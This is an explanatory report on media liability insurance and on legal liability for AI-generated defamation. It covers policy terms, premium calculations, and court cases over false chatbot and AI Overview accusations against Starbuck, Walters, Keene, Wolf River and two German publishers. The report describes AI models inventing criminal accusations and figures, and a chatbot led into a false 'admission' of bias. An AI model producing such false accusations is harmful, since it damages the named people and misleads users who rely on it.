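However, a larger model adds little if it still has only the text to work from. Searching for evidence takes time, and users may not accept a long wait for every answer. The company might also prevent more harm by training the original model to answer "I don't know", because that could improve every output, including those that no filter flags.

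For false accusations, the most promising use of extra money is therefore to run a cheap check for named people and accusations on every output, then search for evidence on the small share that it flags. If the search found no support, the model could leave out the accusation and still answer the rest of the question. Users would wait a few seconds longer for a flagged answer, such as one about a councillor's alleged bribes, but other answers would take no longer than usual.

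## How do insurers price the risk in everything a publisher prints?

Lawyers don't review most of what a newspaper prints, and the stories they do review can still end up in court. Publishers can transfer part of this risk by buying media liability insurance. Rough Notes' *Media/Communications Liability*, an explainer from an American insurance trade magazine, dates this insurance to the 1930s, when newspaper publishers wanted protection against libel claims. Publishers need a separate policy because a common form of general business insurance excludes claims from publishing or broadcasting.

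The insurer can't read everything either. It prices a whole year of articles before they are written, using what the publisher discloses about its business, procedures and past claims.

### What the policy covers

Media/Professional Insurance's *Multimedia Liability Policy* (2007), an American policy, covers the claims that a libel reviewer looks for, including defamation, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement. It also covers trespass and broken promises to confidential sources.

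These policies also cover negligent errors. If a food column describes a poisonous mushroom as edible and a reader falls ill, Media/Professional's policy would cover the reader's claim. OneBeacon's *Media Advantage Policy* (2005) covers negligent errors too but excludes physical injury, so it would probably not pay.

Under the *Multimedia Liability Policy*, a written demand for a correction counts as a claim even before a lawsuit. The insurer contributes to the lawyer's fees for answering it, but doesn't pay to reprint or correct the item. Both policies let the publisher decide whether to correct, but the Digital Media Law Project's *Media Liability Insurance* warns that some insurers want a say in that decision, since a correction can reduce damages in many American states.

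Both are occurrence policies, which cover anything published during the policy year, however late the lawsuit arrives. A claims-made policy instead covers claims that arrive during the year. An insurer that sells an occurrence policy may not know for a long time whether it charged enough. For example, the lawsuit over the Palin editorial, which appeared in 2017, was still in litigation in 2026.

A lawyer's approval can also decide whether the publisher is covered. Media/Professional's policy excludes acts that a court finds criminal or fraudulent, unless the publisher's lawyer approved them in advance in the good-faith belief that the First Amendment protected them. OneBeacon makes a similar exception and also covers a publisher that defied a court order, if the publisher's lawyer had authorised doing so on constitutional grounds.

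### What the insurer pays on one claim

Suppose a newspaper's policy has a limit of $1 million per claim and $2 million per year, with a retention of $50,000. A businessman sues. The newspaper spends $450,000 on lawyers and then settles for $900,000, so the claim costs $1.35 million.

The newspaper pays the first $50,000 and the insurer pays the next $1 million, which is its limit. The newspaper also has to pay the remaining $300,000, for a total of $350,000.

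This calculation assumes that defence costs count toward the limit, as they do in both policies, so every dollar spent on lawyers leaves a dollar less for the settlement. If they didn't count, the insurer would pay the whole settlement and all but $50,000 of the legal fees. AXIS, another large media insurer, sells both kinds of policy.

Some policies also have co-insurance, which means the publisher pays a percentage of the loss above the retention. With 10% co-insurance, a newspaper might pay $100,000 of the $1 million that the insurer would otherwise cover.

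Two claims of this size would use up the aggregate limit, and the insurer would pay nothing towards a third. Journalists who buy cover through an association should check whether all the members share one aggregate limit. If they do, a large claim against one member leaves less for everyone else.

Insurers and publishers can also disagree about when to settle. Thomas Kopp, who negotiated media claims for the insurer AIG, told an industry panel in 2004 that media companies don't like paying to get rid of a case because they have a reputation to protect, according to Insurance Journal. Some policies therefore contain a "hammer clause", which reduces a publisher's cover if it refuses a settlement the insurer wants. If the insurer could settle for $100,000 but the publisher refuses and the case ends up costing $400,000, the publisher would pay the extra $300,000 under a strict hammer clause.

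GIJN's *Freelancing*, a guide to media liability insurance, says publishers can often avoid these clauses or negotiate milder ones. OneBeacon's policy sends such disagreements to negotiation or mediation, and Chubb's *Media Liability Insurance Coverage Highlights* promises American customers full control over settlements.

### How an underwriter reads an application

An underwriter decides whether an insurance company will offer cover and at what price. Mutual Insurance Company Limited's *New York Press Association- Global Multimedia Liability Application Form* shows what an underwriter wants to know about a newspaper. Suppose a weekly with revenue of $2 million and a circulation of 15,000 applies.

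According to Rough Notes, insurers have based their rates largely on circulation for newspapers, sales for book publishers and advertising charges for radio and television stations. These figures measure the size of the risk. A newspaper with a larger circulation usually prints more stories, and more people read each mistake.

Circulation is only a rough guide to risk, though. A newspaper that doubles its readership with better sports coverage doesn't print twice as many accusations. The weekly must therefore divide its content into categories such as children's, religious, financial and political, and state how much of each it produces itself. An outside supplier may have agreed by contract to pay for any claim over an article it wrote.

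Next, the weekly has to say what percentage of its content is investigative and whether its reporters rely on confidential sources, use hidden cameras or accompany the police on patrol. Investigative work worries insurers. One executive told GIJN that investigative journalists will eventually get sued.

The underwriter then asks whether a lawyer reviews all content before publication. Few newspapers can truthfully say yes, so most must describe what triggers a legal review and when they consult an outside law firm. "A lawyer reads every story that accuses a named person of a crime" is probably a better answer than "the editor calls our lawyer when something looks risky", because it lets the underwriter predict which stories the lawyer will see.

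The most revealing question may be when the newspaper would ignore legal advice. If the weekly answers that its editor can overrule the lawyer on an important enough story, the insurer knows it may have to pay for a risk the lawyer warned about. The weekly must also say whether it has written guidelines for correction requests and how often it trains staff in media law.

Finally, the insurer wants ten years of losses "on a ground-up basis", meaning the full cost of each claim, including the part within the retention. Suppose the weekly had three claims of $20,000 each under a policy with a $25,000 retention. Its previous insurer would have paid nothing, but a new insurer offering a $10,000 retention would have paid $30,000.

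The ten-year period matters because a clean record can be luck. A newspaper that averages one claim every five years still has a 37% chance of going five years without one and a 14% chance of going ten. An underwriter therefore can't learn much about a small newspaper from even ten years of data, and also has to rely on the paper's size, content and procedures.

The applications from AXIS (2009) and Chubb's Australian business, Chubb's *Media Liability Proposal Form*, cover much of the same ground.

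| | Mutual Insurance Company | AXIS | Chubb (Australia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Whether lawyers review everything; triggers; when the publisher would ignore advice | How the publisher uses in-house and outside lawyers; number of in-house media specialists | Who reviews content and their experience; how often outside lawyers do so |
| Corrections | Whether written guidelines exist | Procedure, and whether written guidelines exist | Policy and practice |
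| Past claims | Ten years | Five years, plus subpoenas for reporters' material | Any past claim, with no time limit |

AXIS also requires websites that let users upload videos or other content to state whether they screen uploads before they appear and whether they use filters or other software to look for copyrighted material. So insurers were asking about automated screening by 2009, at least for copyright. Chubb asks broadcasters what delay device they use for live programmes.

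A newer form, Philadelphia Consolidated Holding Corp.'s *Media Liability Cover Pro Application* (2023), asks book authors to attach any vetting letter from a lawyer and to say whether the publisher has fact-checked the work.

Publishers have good reason to answer insurance application questions accurately. Under Media/Professional's policy, the application becomes part of the contract. Chubb warns Australian applicants that if they withhold relevant information, it may cancel the policy or pay less on a claim. A newspaper that promises on its application to have a lawyer read every investigation, and then skips one, could face a dispute with its insurer as well as a lawsuit.

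### How much do the answers change the price?

Insurers rarely say how they price this risk. Rough Notes calls the limit and the retention "major factors" and says risk management procedures also have an important bearing on the premium, but gives no figures. Legal review can also be a condition of getting any cover. According to the Digital Media Law Project, some insurers require applicants to pay a lawyer for a written opinion on their chances of being sued.

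American insurers file their rates with state regulators for many kinds of insurance, and a filing can show the base rate and any credits and surcharges. No filing that gives a credit for legal review of media content seems to be readily available to the public.

New York's rules help explain why. In the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, *Coding of class 1, class 2, and class 3 risks* lists media liability as a special risk, along with amusement parks and kidnap insurance. Under the *Introduction* to these rules, insurers can generally write special risks without filing their rates or policy forms. An underwriter in New York can therefore give a newspaper a discount for having lawyers without publishing the amount. Other states have their own rules, so a filing may exist elsewhere.

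### From claims to a premium

Insurers start by multiplying frequency, the expected number of claims, by severity, the average cost of each. Suppose a publisher expects two claims a year, each costing $150,000 including legal fees, and pays the first $50,000 of each claim itself, an amount called the retention. The insurer expects to pay the remaining $100,000 per claim, or $200,000 a year.

The insurer also has to pay its staff and brokers, and it wants to make a profit. If 65% of the premium goes to claims, the premium is $200,000 ÷ 0.65, or about $308,000.

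Doubling the retention to $100,000 halves the insurer's share of each claim and therefore the premium. The publisher saves money on average but can lose more in a bad year.

| | Premium | Total cost to the publisher with two claims | Total cost with five claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 retention | $308,000 | $408,000 | $558,000 |
| $100,000 retention | $154,000 | $354,000 | $654,000 |
| No insurance | None | $300,000 | $750,000 |

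In an average year, the publisher would do best without insurance. It pays the insurer so that a bad year does less damage.

The saving from a higher retention depends on how costs are spread across claims. If one claim costs $20,000 and the other $280,000, the average is $150,000. With a $50,000 retention, the insurer pays nothing on the small claim and $230,000 on the large one. Doubling the retention to $100,000 reduces its payment only to $180,000, so the premium falls by 22% instead of half.

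### Does insurance make publishers less careful?

A publisher that pays less for its mistakes has less reason to prevent them, a problem economists call moral hazard. In the earlier example of the crime report, a £50 legal read saved an expected £100 on a possible £100,000 claim. But if the publisher is insured with a £25,000 retention, its expected saving is only £25, so it has no immediate financial reason to pay for the read. The other £75 goes to the insurer.

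A retention of £50,000 would raise the publisher's saving to £50, just enough to cover the read. This is one way higher retentions encourage care. At the 2004 panel, Kopp said they were making publishers more sensitive to the cost of defending a claim. Eric Seyfried of the insurance broker Marsh said film studios and book publishers had become better at managing risk as insurance prices rose and they kept more of the risk themselves. Both were giving professional impressions and offered no figures.

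An insurer can also protect itself by requiring legal review or charging less to publishers that use it. Suppose a review programme prevents one claim every two years in the dollar example with a $50,000 retention. Each year, the publisher would save $25,000 in retentions and the insurer would save $50,000 in claims, which could reduce the premium by about $77,000. If the programme cost $60,000 a year, it would save the publisher money only if the insurer passed on more than $35,000 of that reduction.

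Publishers have reasons to be careful beyond the retention they pay on a claim. Editors lose time and sometimes their reputation in a lawsuit, and every claim goes into the loss record that the next underwriter reads.

### Why twice the cover does not cost twice as much

Members of the National Press Club, a journalists' organisation in Washington, D.C., can buy cover at the prices published in *Media Professional Liability Insurance*. The application names CFC Underwriting as the company that uses the answers to provide the insurance. It doesn't name the insurer that pays the claims, which may be a different company.

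| Limit | Premium, revenue up to $250,000 | Premium, revenue $250,000 to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $400 | $500 |
| $500,000 | $500 | $850 |
| $1 million | $850 | $1,000 |
| $2 million | $1,250 | $1,500 |

These prices exclude taxes and a broker's fee of $75 to $150. For members with the lowest revenue, the highest limit is eight times the lowest, but the premium is only about three times as much. Each $1,000 of cover costs them $1.60 at the lowest limit and about 63 cents at the highest.

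The reason is that most claims never reach the higher limits. Nearly every claim the insurer pays uses part of the first $250,000, while only a very expensive one uses the second million. If *X* is the cost of a claim above the retention, the insurer's expected payment on it under a limit *L* is

∫₀ᴸ P(*X* > *x*) d*x*.

An insurer's expected cost for each extra dollar of cover is one dollar times the probability that a claim reaches that amount. This probability can't increase as the amount rises, so an extra dollar of cover should never cost more than the one before it.

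The price list doesn't quite follow this rule. In the lower revenue band, raising cover from $250,000 to $500,000 costs 40 cents per extra $1,000, and raising it from there to $1 million costs 70 cents. The prices probably reflect rounding and competition as well as expected losses. Prices also vary between insurers. GIJN mentions a freelance journalist whom AXIS quoted $718 for $250,000 of cover and $1,049 for $1 million in 2017. Four times the cover would have cost that journalist 46% more, while in the lower band of the Press Club's list it costs more than twice as much.

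The Press Club's prices apply only to journalists who declare that they do no investigative, exposé, adult or true-crime work. Others must fill in a supplementary form, and the underwriters decide case by case whether to cover them and how much more to charge. For comparison, GIJN gives a minimum of $2,500 a year for a small American media organisation in early 2020.

### What do claims cost?

An insurer can lose money on a lawsuit that the publisher wins. At the 2004 panel, Kopp said that sought-after defence lawyers charged $500 to $800 an hour. At $600 an hour, 250 hours of work would cost $150,000, as much as the average claim in the example, before any damages.

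Sandra Baron of the Media Law Resource Center told the same panel that media companies had won about 54% of the 503 trials in a survey. The average award against them had risen from $1.5 million in 1980 to $3.5 million in 2000, and about 45% of verdicts were above $1 million. Most lawsuits against newspapers were in smaller markets, which is a concern for insurers of local weeklies. Trials had become much rarer, probably because more cases were settling, but Baron said nobody knew how much the settlements and legal fees totaled.

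These figures are more than twenty years old, and some recent payments have been far larger. In April 2023, Fox News agreed to pay the voting-machine company Dominion $787.5 million over false claims that its machines rigged the 2020 presidential election. Newsmax, a smaller channel, settled with Dominion for $67 million in 2025. In December 2024, ABC News agreed to give $15 million to Donald Trump's future presidential library to settle a libel suit. Juries have also awarded large sums, including $5 million against CNN in January 2025 and the $9.25 million against the New York Times in the Spears case.

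These cases are a poor guide to the average claim because small settlements rarely make the news. Policy limits also cap insurers' direct losses. An insurer that sold Fox a $10 million limit would have paid at most $10 million of the $787.5 million. But a verdict like the one in the Spears case would use up most of a $10 million limit, the highest that Philadelphia Consolidated Holding Corp. lists, even before legal fees.

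Large verdicts can still raise premiums indirectly, because plaintiffs may ask for more in settlement talks and publishers may buy higher coverage limits. It is unclear how much premiums have risen since 2023, because insurers publish few media liability prices and the available quotes come from different companies and years.

Premiums also depend on how many insurers compete for the business. In 2004, Seyfried said that costs had grown explosively for film studios and book publishers, which had few insurers to choose from. More insurers were competing to cover news organisations, and prices there were softer, partly because the First Amendment made them safer to insure. Two publishers with the same expected losses could therefore pay very different premiums.

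### How insurers average their losses

Suppose an insurer covers only the publisher in the example, which expects two claims a year. The $308,000 premium would pay for three $100,000 claims, but not four. If claims arise independently at a steady rate, the insurer would face four or more in about 14% of years and lose money in those years, even before its own expenses.

With 100 such publishers, the insurer expects 200 claims. That number typically varies from year to year by about 14 claims (one standard deviation), or 7% of the total, compared with 71% for the single publisher. The premiums from all 100 would pay for about 307 claims, and chance alone would almost never produce that many.

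Real claims vary much more in cost. Tracie Zamarra, an underwriter at an AIG company, told the 2004 panel that underwriters expect a "major pop", or very large loss, every four years. If that loss is $2 million, the insurer needs to set aside $500,000 a year, or $5,000 from each of the 100 publishers.

This averaging works because newspaper stories mostly go wrong for separate reasons. A reporter in Buffalo who misreads a court file doesn't make a mistake in Albany more likely. A false syndicated column printed in 50 newspapers is an exception, because one error could lead to 50 claims at once.

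### Several claims from one story

A single story can also lead to several lawsuits, which policies usually treat as one loss with one retention and one limit. Media/Professional's policy combines publications that concern the same or a related subject or person, or that share common facts, however often the publisher repeats or alters them. OneBeacon's wording is similar.

In the earlier hypothetical bribery story, Councilwoman Whitlock, her two colleagues and Harrow Homes might all sue the newspaper. Suppose its insurance policy has a $50,000 retention, a $1 million limit per loss and a $2 million aggregate limit.

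| | Newspaper pays if the claims count as one loss | Newspaper pays if they count as four losses |
|---|---|---|
| Four claims of $150,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Four claims of $500,000 | $1 million | $200,000 |

Combining the claims helps the newspaper if they are small, because it pays only one retention. If they are large, all four plaintiffs draw on the same $1 million, and the newspaper pays anything above that.

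The clause also applies across policy years. If the newspaper publishes its first article about Whitlock in December and repeats the accusation in January, the January article falls under the limit and retention that applied in December, even if the newspaper has since bought a new policy. Read literally, the wording could even combine two unrelated stories about the mayor, because both concern the same person, though a publisher that needed the second limit would probably dispute that reading.

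## Who answers in law for a false statement by a model?

A newspaper's insurer can tell whom a plaintiff will sue over a false story, because the newspaper chose and printed the words. No person chooses the words of a model's output, and courts have only begun to decide whether the company that runs the model is liable for them. By December 2026, OpenAI had won one American case on the evidence, at least three cases against Google were unresolved, and a German court had ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about two publishing companies.

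### From Walters to Starbuck

Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia in June 2023. *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit* (Brown and Hummel, 2024) reports that a ChatGPT user was researching a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, and the response suggested that Walters was embezzling from the group. The judge let the case go ahead in January 2024. In May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

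*Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a later Delaware opinion, summarises why Walters lost against OpenAI. A reasonable reader could not have taken the answer as fact, given how the user received it, including OpenAI's disclaimers. Walters also failed to show actual malice. He argued that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could invent things, but he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. Similarly, a newspaper's general knowledge that some of its stories contain errors doesn't amount to actual malice about any one story.

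Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and film-maker, says he warned Google first. In December 2023, he learned that Bard, its chatbot at the time, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X, tagging Google's chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. He complained on X again in February 2024. Two days later, the employee wrote that she had tried and failed to help him and had resigned. Google's legal department later received two letters from him, dated 31 July and 12 August 2025.

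His lawsuit concerns 22 outputs from 14 August to 17 October 2025. According to his complaint, Google's AI tools falsely stated that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had been convicted of assault in 2001, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Four of the outputs falsely placed him at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021.

On 24 July 2026, the judge refused to dismiss the case. This was a ruling on the pleadings, so the judge had to take the factual allegations as true and ask only whether Starbuck could possibly win. Federal courts apply a slightly stricter standard, which is whether a claim is plausible. Google did not argue that the outputs were true, and it accepted for the sake of argument that an AI output can be defamatory. The judge therefore left the new legal questions about AI undecided, as Claims Journal (2026) reports.

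Google argued that Starbuck had not shown publication, because he had not said who received the outputs or in what circumstances. Starbuck had mentioned his children and colleagues, two unnamed people who had raised the accusations with him, and 2,843,917 other users, a figure that came from Google's chatbot. Google objected that he could not accuse the chatbot of constant falsehoods and then rely on it for this number. The judge replied that the tool might track its users and have counted them correctly.

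This was enough to let the lawsuit continue, but the figure is poor evidence. A chatbot doesn't normally have access to other users' conversations, so it may well have made up the number too. Google's records could show the actual number. Starbuck's lawyer also acknowledged that having to identify the two unnamed people would probably become a problem later.

Google's second argument was about actual malice, which Starbuck has to prove because both sides treat him as a public figure. He must eventually show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the people responsible for the outputs acted with actual malice, rather than Google as a whole. Google pointed out that his letters had gone to its lawyers, not its engineers, and that he hadn't shown the court what the letters said. The judge answered that the letters might have listed the same false claims, and that the lawyers might be among the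 people who police the outputs. The judge also refused to disregard the complaints about Bard, since Google had combined it with Gemini, its newer AI product.

Starbuck's oddest evidence of malice is an "admission", also generated by the chatbot, that Google had deliberately biased it against people whose politics its executives disliked. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines this theory, which the judge called "sensational" but would not rule out before the two sides had gathered evidence. Google says Starbuck manipulated the chatbot into producing the admission. That is quite possible, because a leading question can make a model generate a false admission as easily as a false accusation.

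Finally, Google argued that Tennessee law applied and that Tennessee does not presume that a false statement caused harm. The judge found that Tennessee accepts emotional distress as harm, and that Starbuck had described death threats and his fear of an attack on his family, so his claim could go ahead under either state's law.

### Whose words are they?

The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I, 2026) decided whose statement an AI output is. Two related publishing companies had complained about AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results. When someone typed the name of the publishers' online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview for that search began with "Yes" and stated that the business was known for dubious practices. It also connected the publishers with other companies and listed typical signs of the supposed scam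 and steps victims could take.

The court held that the overview was Google's own statement, for three reasons that PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) also sets out. First, the overview evaluated the search results in its own words and order. Second, it made claims that none of the linked pages contained, and the first source it listed was a law firm's warning unrelated to the publishers. Third, the publishers would have had nobody to sue if Google were not responsible, because no website had made these accusations.

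Google relied on a 2018 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, under which a search engine has to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. That court reasoned that a search engine cannot check the whole internet and that people need one to use the internet. The Munich judges found that neither point applied to overviews, because Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it and users can find those pages without the overview.

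Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The German claim was also easier to win than an American one in one respect, because the publishers could get an order against a false statement without proving that anyone at Google was at fault. But they received no damages.

The judges went through the overviews claim by claim, much as a libel lawyer reads a draft. They prohibited eight claims about one company and seven about the other, and threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. They allowed the claim that the publishers worked with a debt collector. It was not damaging enough for Google to have to prove it true, and the publishers had not shown it was false. They also rejected a complaint about a sentence that did not appear in either overview and was at most a conclusion readers might draw. Google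 had to pay 80% of the court costs.

The judgment dates from 28 May 2026, although some reports give a date in June, when the news came out. It is an interim injunction, and *Google to challenge German ruling* (Foo, 2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal, so a higher court may disagree.

### Does a warning label help?

A newspaper that printed "may contain errors" on its front page would probably still lose a libel case over a false story. AI companies put similar warnings next to outputs and argue that users therefore don't take the outputs as fact.

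Warnings helped OpenAI in *Walters*, where the evidence showed which ones users received. In *Starbuck*, Google asked the judge to consider its disclaimers, but the judge did not know which ones users had seen or how prominent they were.

Google also argued in Munich that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that a publisher remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. German courts already apply this rule to front-page headlines, since many people read nothing else. The overview's text contained no warning, and users saw further information about it only if they clicked a three-dot symbol. The judges added that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. Any company that advertises its model as a way to save time would find this point difficult to answer.

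In an Illinois case that raises the same question, James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, sued Google over AI Overviews that allegedly said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Google told the court in January 2026 that its disclaimers would stop ordinary users from taking the overviews as fact, according to *Google* (2026), from the legal news service Mealey's. The judge let part of the case proceed in September and treated whether a disclaimer had appeared at all as a disputed fact, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

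How readers behave may matter more than the label's wording. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says it lost customers because AI Overviews falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued it. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even though the chief executive had explained that the claim was false, according to the complaint quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). If that account is accurate, a general warning that AI can make mistakes would probably not have saved the contract either.

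A disclaimer also reaches only the user who sees the output. Someone who hears the accusation from that user gets no warning.

### What is fault when nobody wrote the sentence?

The main elements of defamation are the same for a newspaper and an AI company, but a plaintiff has to prove some of them differently.

| | Newspaper | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Whose statement is it? | The newspaper's, even if it is quoting someone | The company's, according to the Munich court; unsettled in the United States |
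| Did anyone else receive it? | Courts presume that somebody read a published article | The plaintiff may need the company's records |
| Whose fault counts? | The journalists who worked on the story | The people responsible for the model, who probably never saw the output |
| What can an earlier complaint prove? | Usually little, unless the newspaper repeats the claim | That those people knew about the problem before later outputs |

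The third row causes the most difficulty. A lawyer can ask a newspaper editor what he believed about a paragraph when he approved it, as Palin's lawyers asked James Bennet, but nobody at Google approved the sentence about Starbuck shooting a man. Actual malice depends on what people at Google knew, not on any information in the model, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) explains. So a public figure will find it very hard to win unless the company had already received a complaint about the statement.

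Private plaintiffs usually need to prove only negligence, and Wolf River appears to be a private plaintiff. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that the government had never sued the company. Wolf River told Google that it had lost $24.7 million in 2024, and later estimated total damages at $110 million to $210 million. Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed the 30-day deadline, so a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026. No court seems to have ruled on the merits since.

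A court would then have to decide what ordinary care means for a model. Wolf River says none of the pages Google cited contained the accusation. A company can automatically check whether a cited page contains a claim, and the Munich judges thought Google could reasonably have done so. Inexpensive source-checking might therefore become part of the standard of care, much as reading the court file is for a reporter.

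American courts sometimes explain negligence with the Hand formula, named after the judge Learned Hand. A precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. This resembles the rule for deciding when a legal read is worth its cost, except that it counts the victim's losses as well as the publisher's. In the earlier example of a billion outputs, which used illustrative figures, a second automated check cost about $12 for each bad output it caught. If the average false accusation did more than $12 of harm, a company that skipped the check would look careless. However, courts in defamation cases usually look at what careful publishers do, and AI companies have no long-established practice that courts could use for comparison.

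### What notice changes

A complaint usually reaches a newspaper after publication. The columnist's email to Bennet about the Palin editorial, for example, came too late to show what Bennet knew when he published it. A refusal to correct an article can be indirect evidence of actual malice.

Because a model keeps producing new outputs, the company may know a statement is false before the model makes it again. Starbuck's second letter is dated two days before the first output in his lawsuit. If the letter described the same accusations and the right people read it, they knew the claims were false while the tool was still generating them. *The Volokh Conspiracy* suggests this might be enough for actual malice.

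The Munich case shows how slowly a company can react. The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026, by letter and email. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that email address, so they resubmitted the complaint through an online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The court did not need to decide whether Google had to check an overview only after a complaint, because Google had received a complaint and still had not compared the overview with its sources.

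The overview had changed by the time of the judgment and included a warning not to confuse the publishers with the dubious company. The judges issued the order anyway, because Google had not made a binding promise to keep the claims out and could not rule out their return.

It is less clear how specific a complaint has to be. Keene says he first complained in May 2025 about claims that he was serving a life sentence. His amended complaint adds overviews from 2026, including one from July that called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and one from September that mentioned a weapons conspiracy. He says he never sold guns and never faced a weapons charge. A company that knows its model has wrongly called Keene a murderer doesn't necessarily know that the model will call him a gun dealer, but it knows that the model makes serious mistakes about him. Starbuck's 2023 complaints raise the same problem,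 since they concerned different falsehoods from an older product. Some proposals would avoid this problem by requiring companies to block a particular claim after notice.

### Does Section 230 cover generated text?

A law that Congress passed after a court case about screening protects American websites from most liability for what their users write. In 1994, an anonymous post on a message board at Prodigy, an early online service, accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Prodigy advertised itself as suitable for families, used software to screen messages for offensive words, and had moderators who could delete posts. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York judge ruled that this control made Prodigy a publisher, as responsible for the accusation as a newspaper would have been. Four years earlier, a federal court had treated CompuServe, a rival service that did not review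 the material in question before it appeared, more like a bookshop, which is liable only if it knows or should know about a libel.

The two rulings gave online services a reason not to screen anything. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information from another "information content provider". A second provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. A federal appeals court held in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) that a service keeps its protection even after someone complains about a post.

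Section 230 arguably doesn't cover AI output, because it protects a service only for information that someone else provided, and it counts anyone even partly responsible for creating the information as a provider. If no website said that Starbuck shot a man, only Google can have provided that claim. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh discusses why the statute doesn't protect AI-generated content. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said that it doesn't cover generative AI.

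Supporters of Section 230 protection argue that a model responds to a user's request by recombining text that other people wrote. Courts have also read the word "responsible" in the statute narrowly. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search result had run together text from two court cases, putting a man's name next to the words "indecency with a child". A federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected Google, because automatically shortening other people's text did not make Google its creator. Supporters also argue that, without protection, companies may make their models refuse to discuss named people at all.

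The case for protection is strongest if a model accurately summarises a false newspaper article, since the accusation came from the newspaper, and much weaker if the model invents the accusation. O'Kroley's search result was misleading, but every word in it came from somewhere else. The Munich court's point about remedies also applies to invented accusations, because a person who cannot sue the AI company has nobody else to sue, except perhaps the user who requested the output.

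None of Google's three arguments in *Starbuck* relied on Section 230, so the judge did not rule on it. No American appeals court seems to have settled whether Section 230 applies to generated text.

### Does screening make a company more liable?

The Prodigy ruling probably gives an AI company little reason to avoid screening its outputs. Screening turned Prodigy from a carrier of other people's words into a publisher. If a court already regards a model's outputs as the company's own statements, screening them cannot make the company any more of a publisher. If Section 230 applies, Congress wrote it so that services could screen content without being treated as publishers for doing so.

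Screening could still hurt the company by creating evidence of what its staff knew. Under *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), a publisher is reckless if it had serious doubts about the truth of a statement. In the earlier example, two classifiers left 18,100 flagged outputs a day, of which 45% contained harmful false accusations. If the company released them all and one accused a politician of taking bribes, the politician's lawyers could argue that staff who knew nearly half contained false accusations must have had serious doubts about each one.

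The company would reply that nobody had read the sentence, and that a classifier's score is not the same as a person doubting it. No court appears to have decided this question. The case against the company would be far weaker if only the first classifier had flagged the output, since fewer than 1% of such outputs were bad.

Failing to check outputs also carries legal risk. The Supreme Court held in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989) that deliberately avoiding the truth can support a finding of actual malice. A private plaintiff could argue that it was negligent not to run an affordable check. In Munich, the court held it against Google that it had not compared its overview with the sources.

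Newspapers face a similar choice. The fact-checker's oversight in the Palin editorial did not make the Times liable, but the newspaper's position would have been much worse if she had reported the error and Bennet had published the sentence anyway. An AI company is therefore probably safer with screening than without it, as long as it blocks, rewrites or checks the accusations it flags before release. A company that records the warnings and releases the text unchanged would give plaintiffs evidence they could not otherwise get.

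## Why is a model's risk harder to insure than a newspaper's?

An insurer can cover 100 newspapers at a price fairly close to their average losses because the newspapers mostly make their mistakes separately. But when companies use the same AI model, a flaw in it reaches all of them at once. The losses then share one cause and don't average out, which insurers call accumulation.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The co-authors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic.

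Suppose 200 companies use the same model to answer customers' questions about local tradespeople. An update makes the model more likely to confuse people with similar names, and it starts attributing one builder's fraud conviction to others. Chatbots at dozens of these companies could then defame dozens of builders in the same week, even though none of the companies changed anything.

### What a small correlation costs

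Suppose an insurer has *n* clients, and each has a chance *p* of making one claim of size *L* in a year. The expected loss is *npL*, whether or not the claims are linked. The variance, which measures how widely the total swings from year to year, does depend on the links. One client's variance is *p*(1 − *p*)*L*², and independent clients' variances simply add up. If the claims have a correlation of *r*, each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of clients adds another *rp*(1 − *p*)*L*². The total is

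variance = *n p* (1 − *p*) *L*² [1 + (*n* − 1) *r*].

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 claim. It also needs capital for bad years, so it holds three standard deviations of total claims, and its investors want a return of 10% a year on that capital. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The premiums below cover the expected loss and this return, but not staff or brokers.

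| Correlation | Expected loss | Standard deviation | Capital | Total premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | $0.31 million | $0.94 million | $1.09 million |
| 0.01 | $1 million | $1.04 million | $3.13 million | $1.31 million |
| 0.1 | $1 million | $3.16 million | $9.48 million | $1.95 million |

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice between any two clients, but 1,000 clients form almost half a million pairs, so it more than triples the standard deviation.

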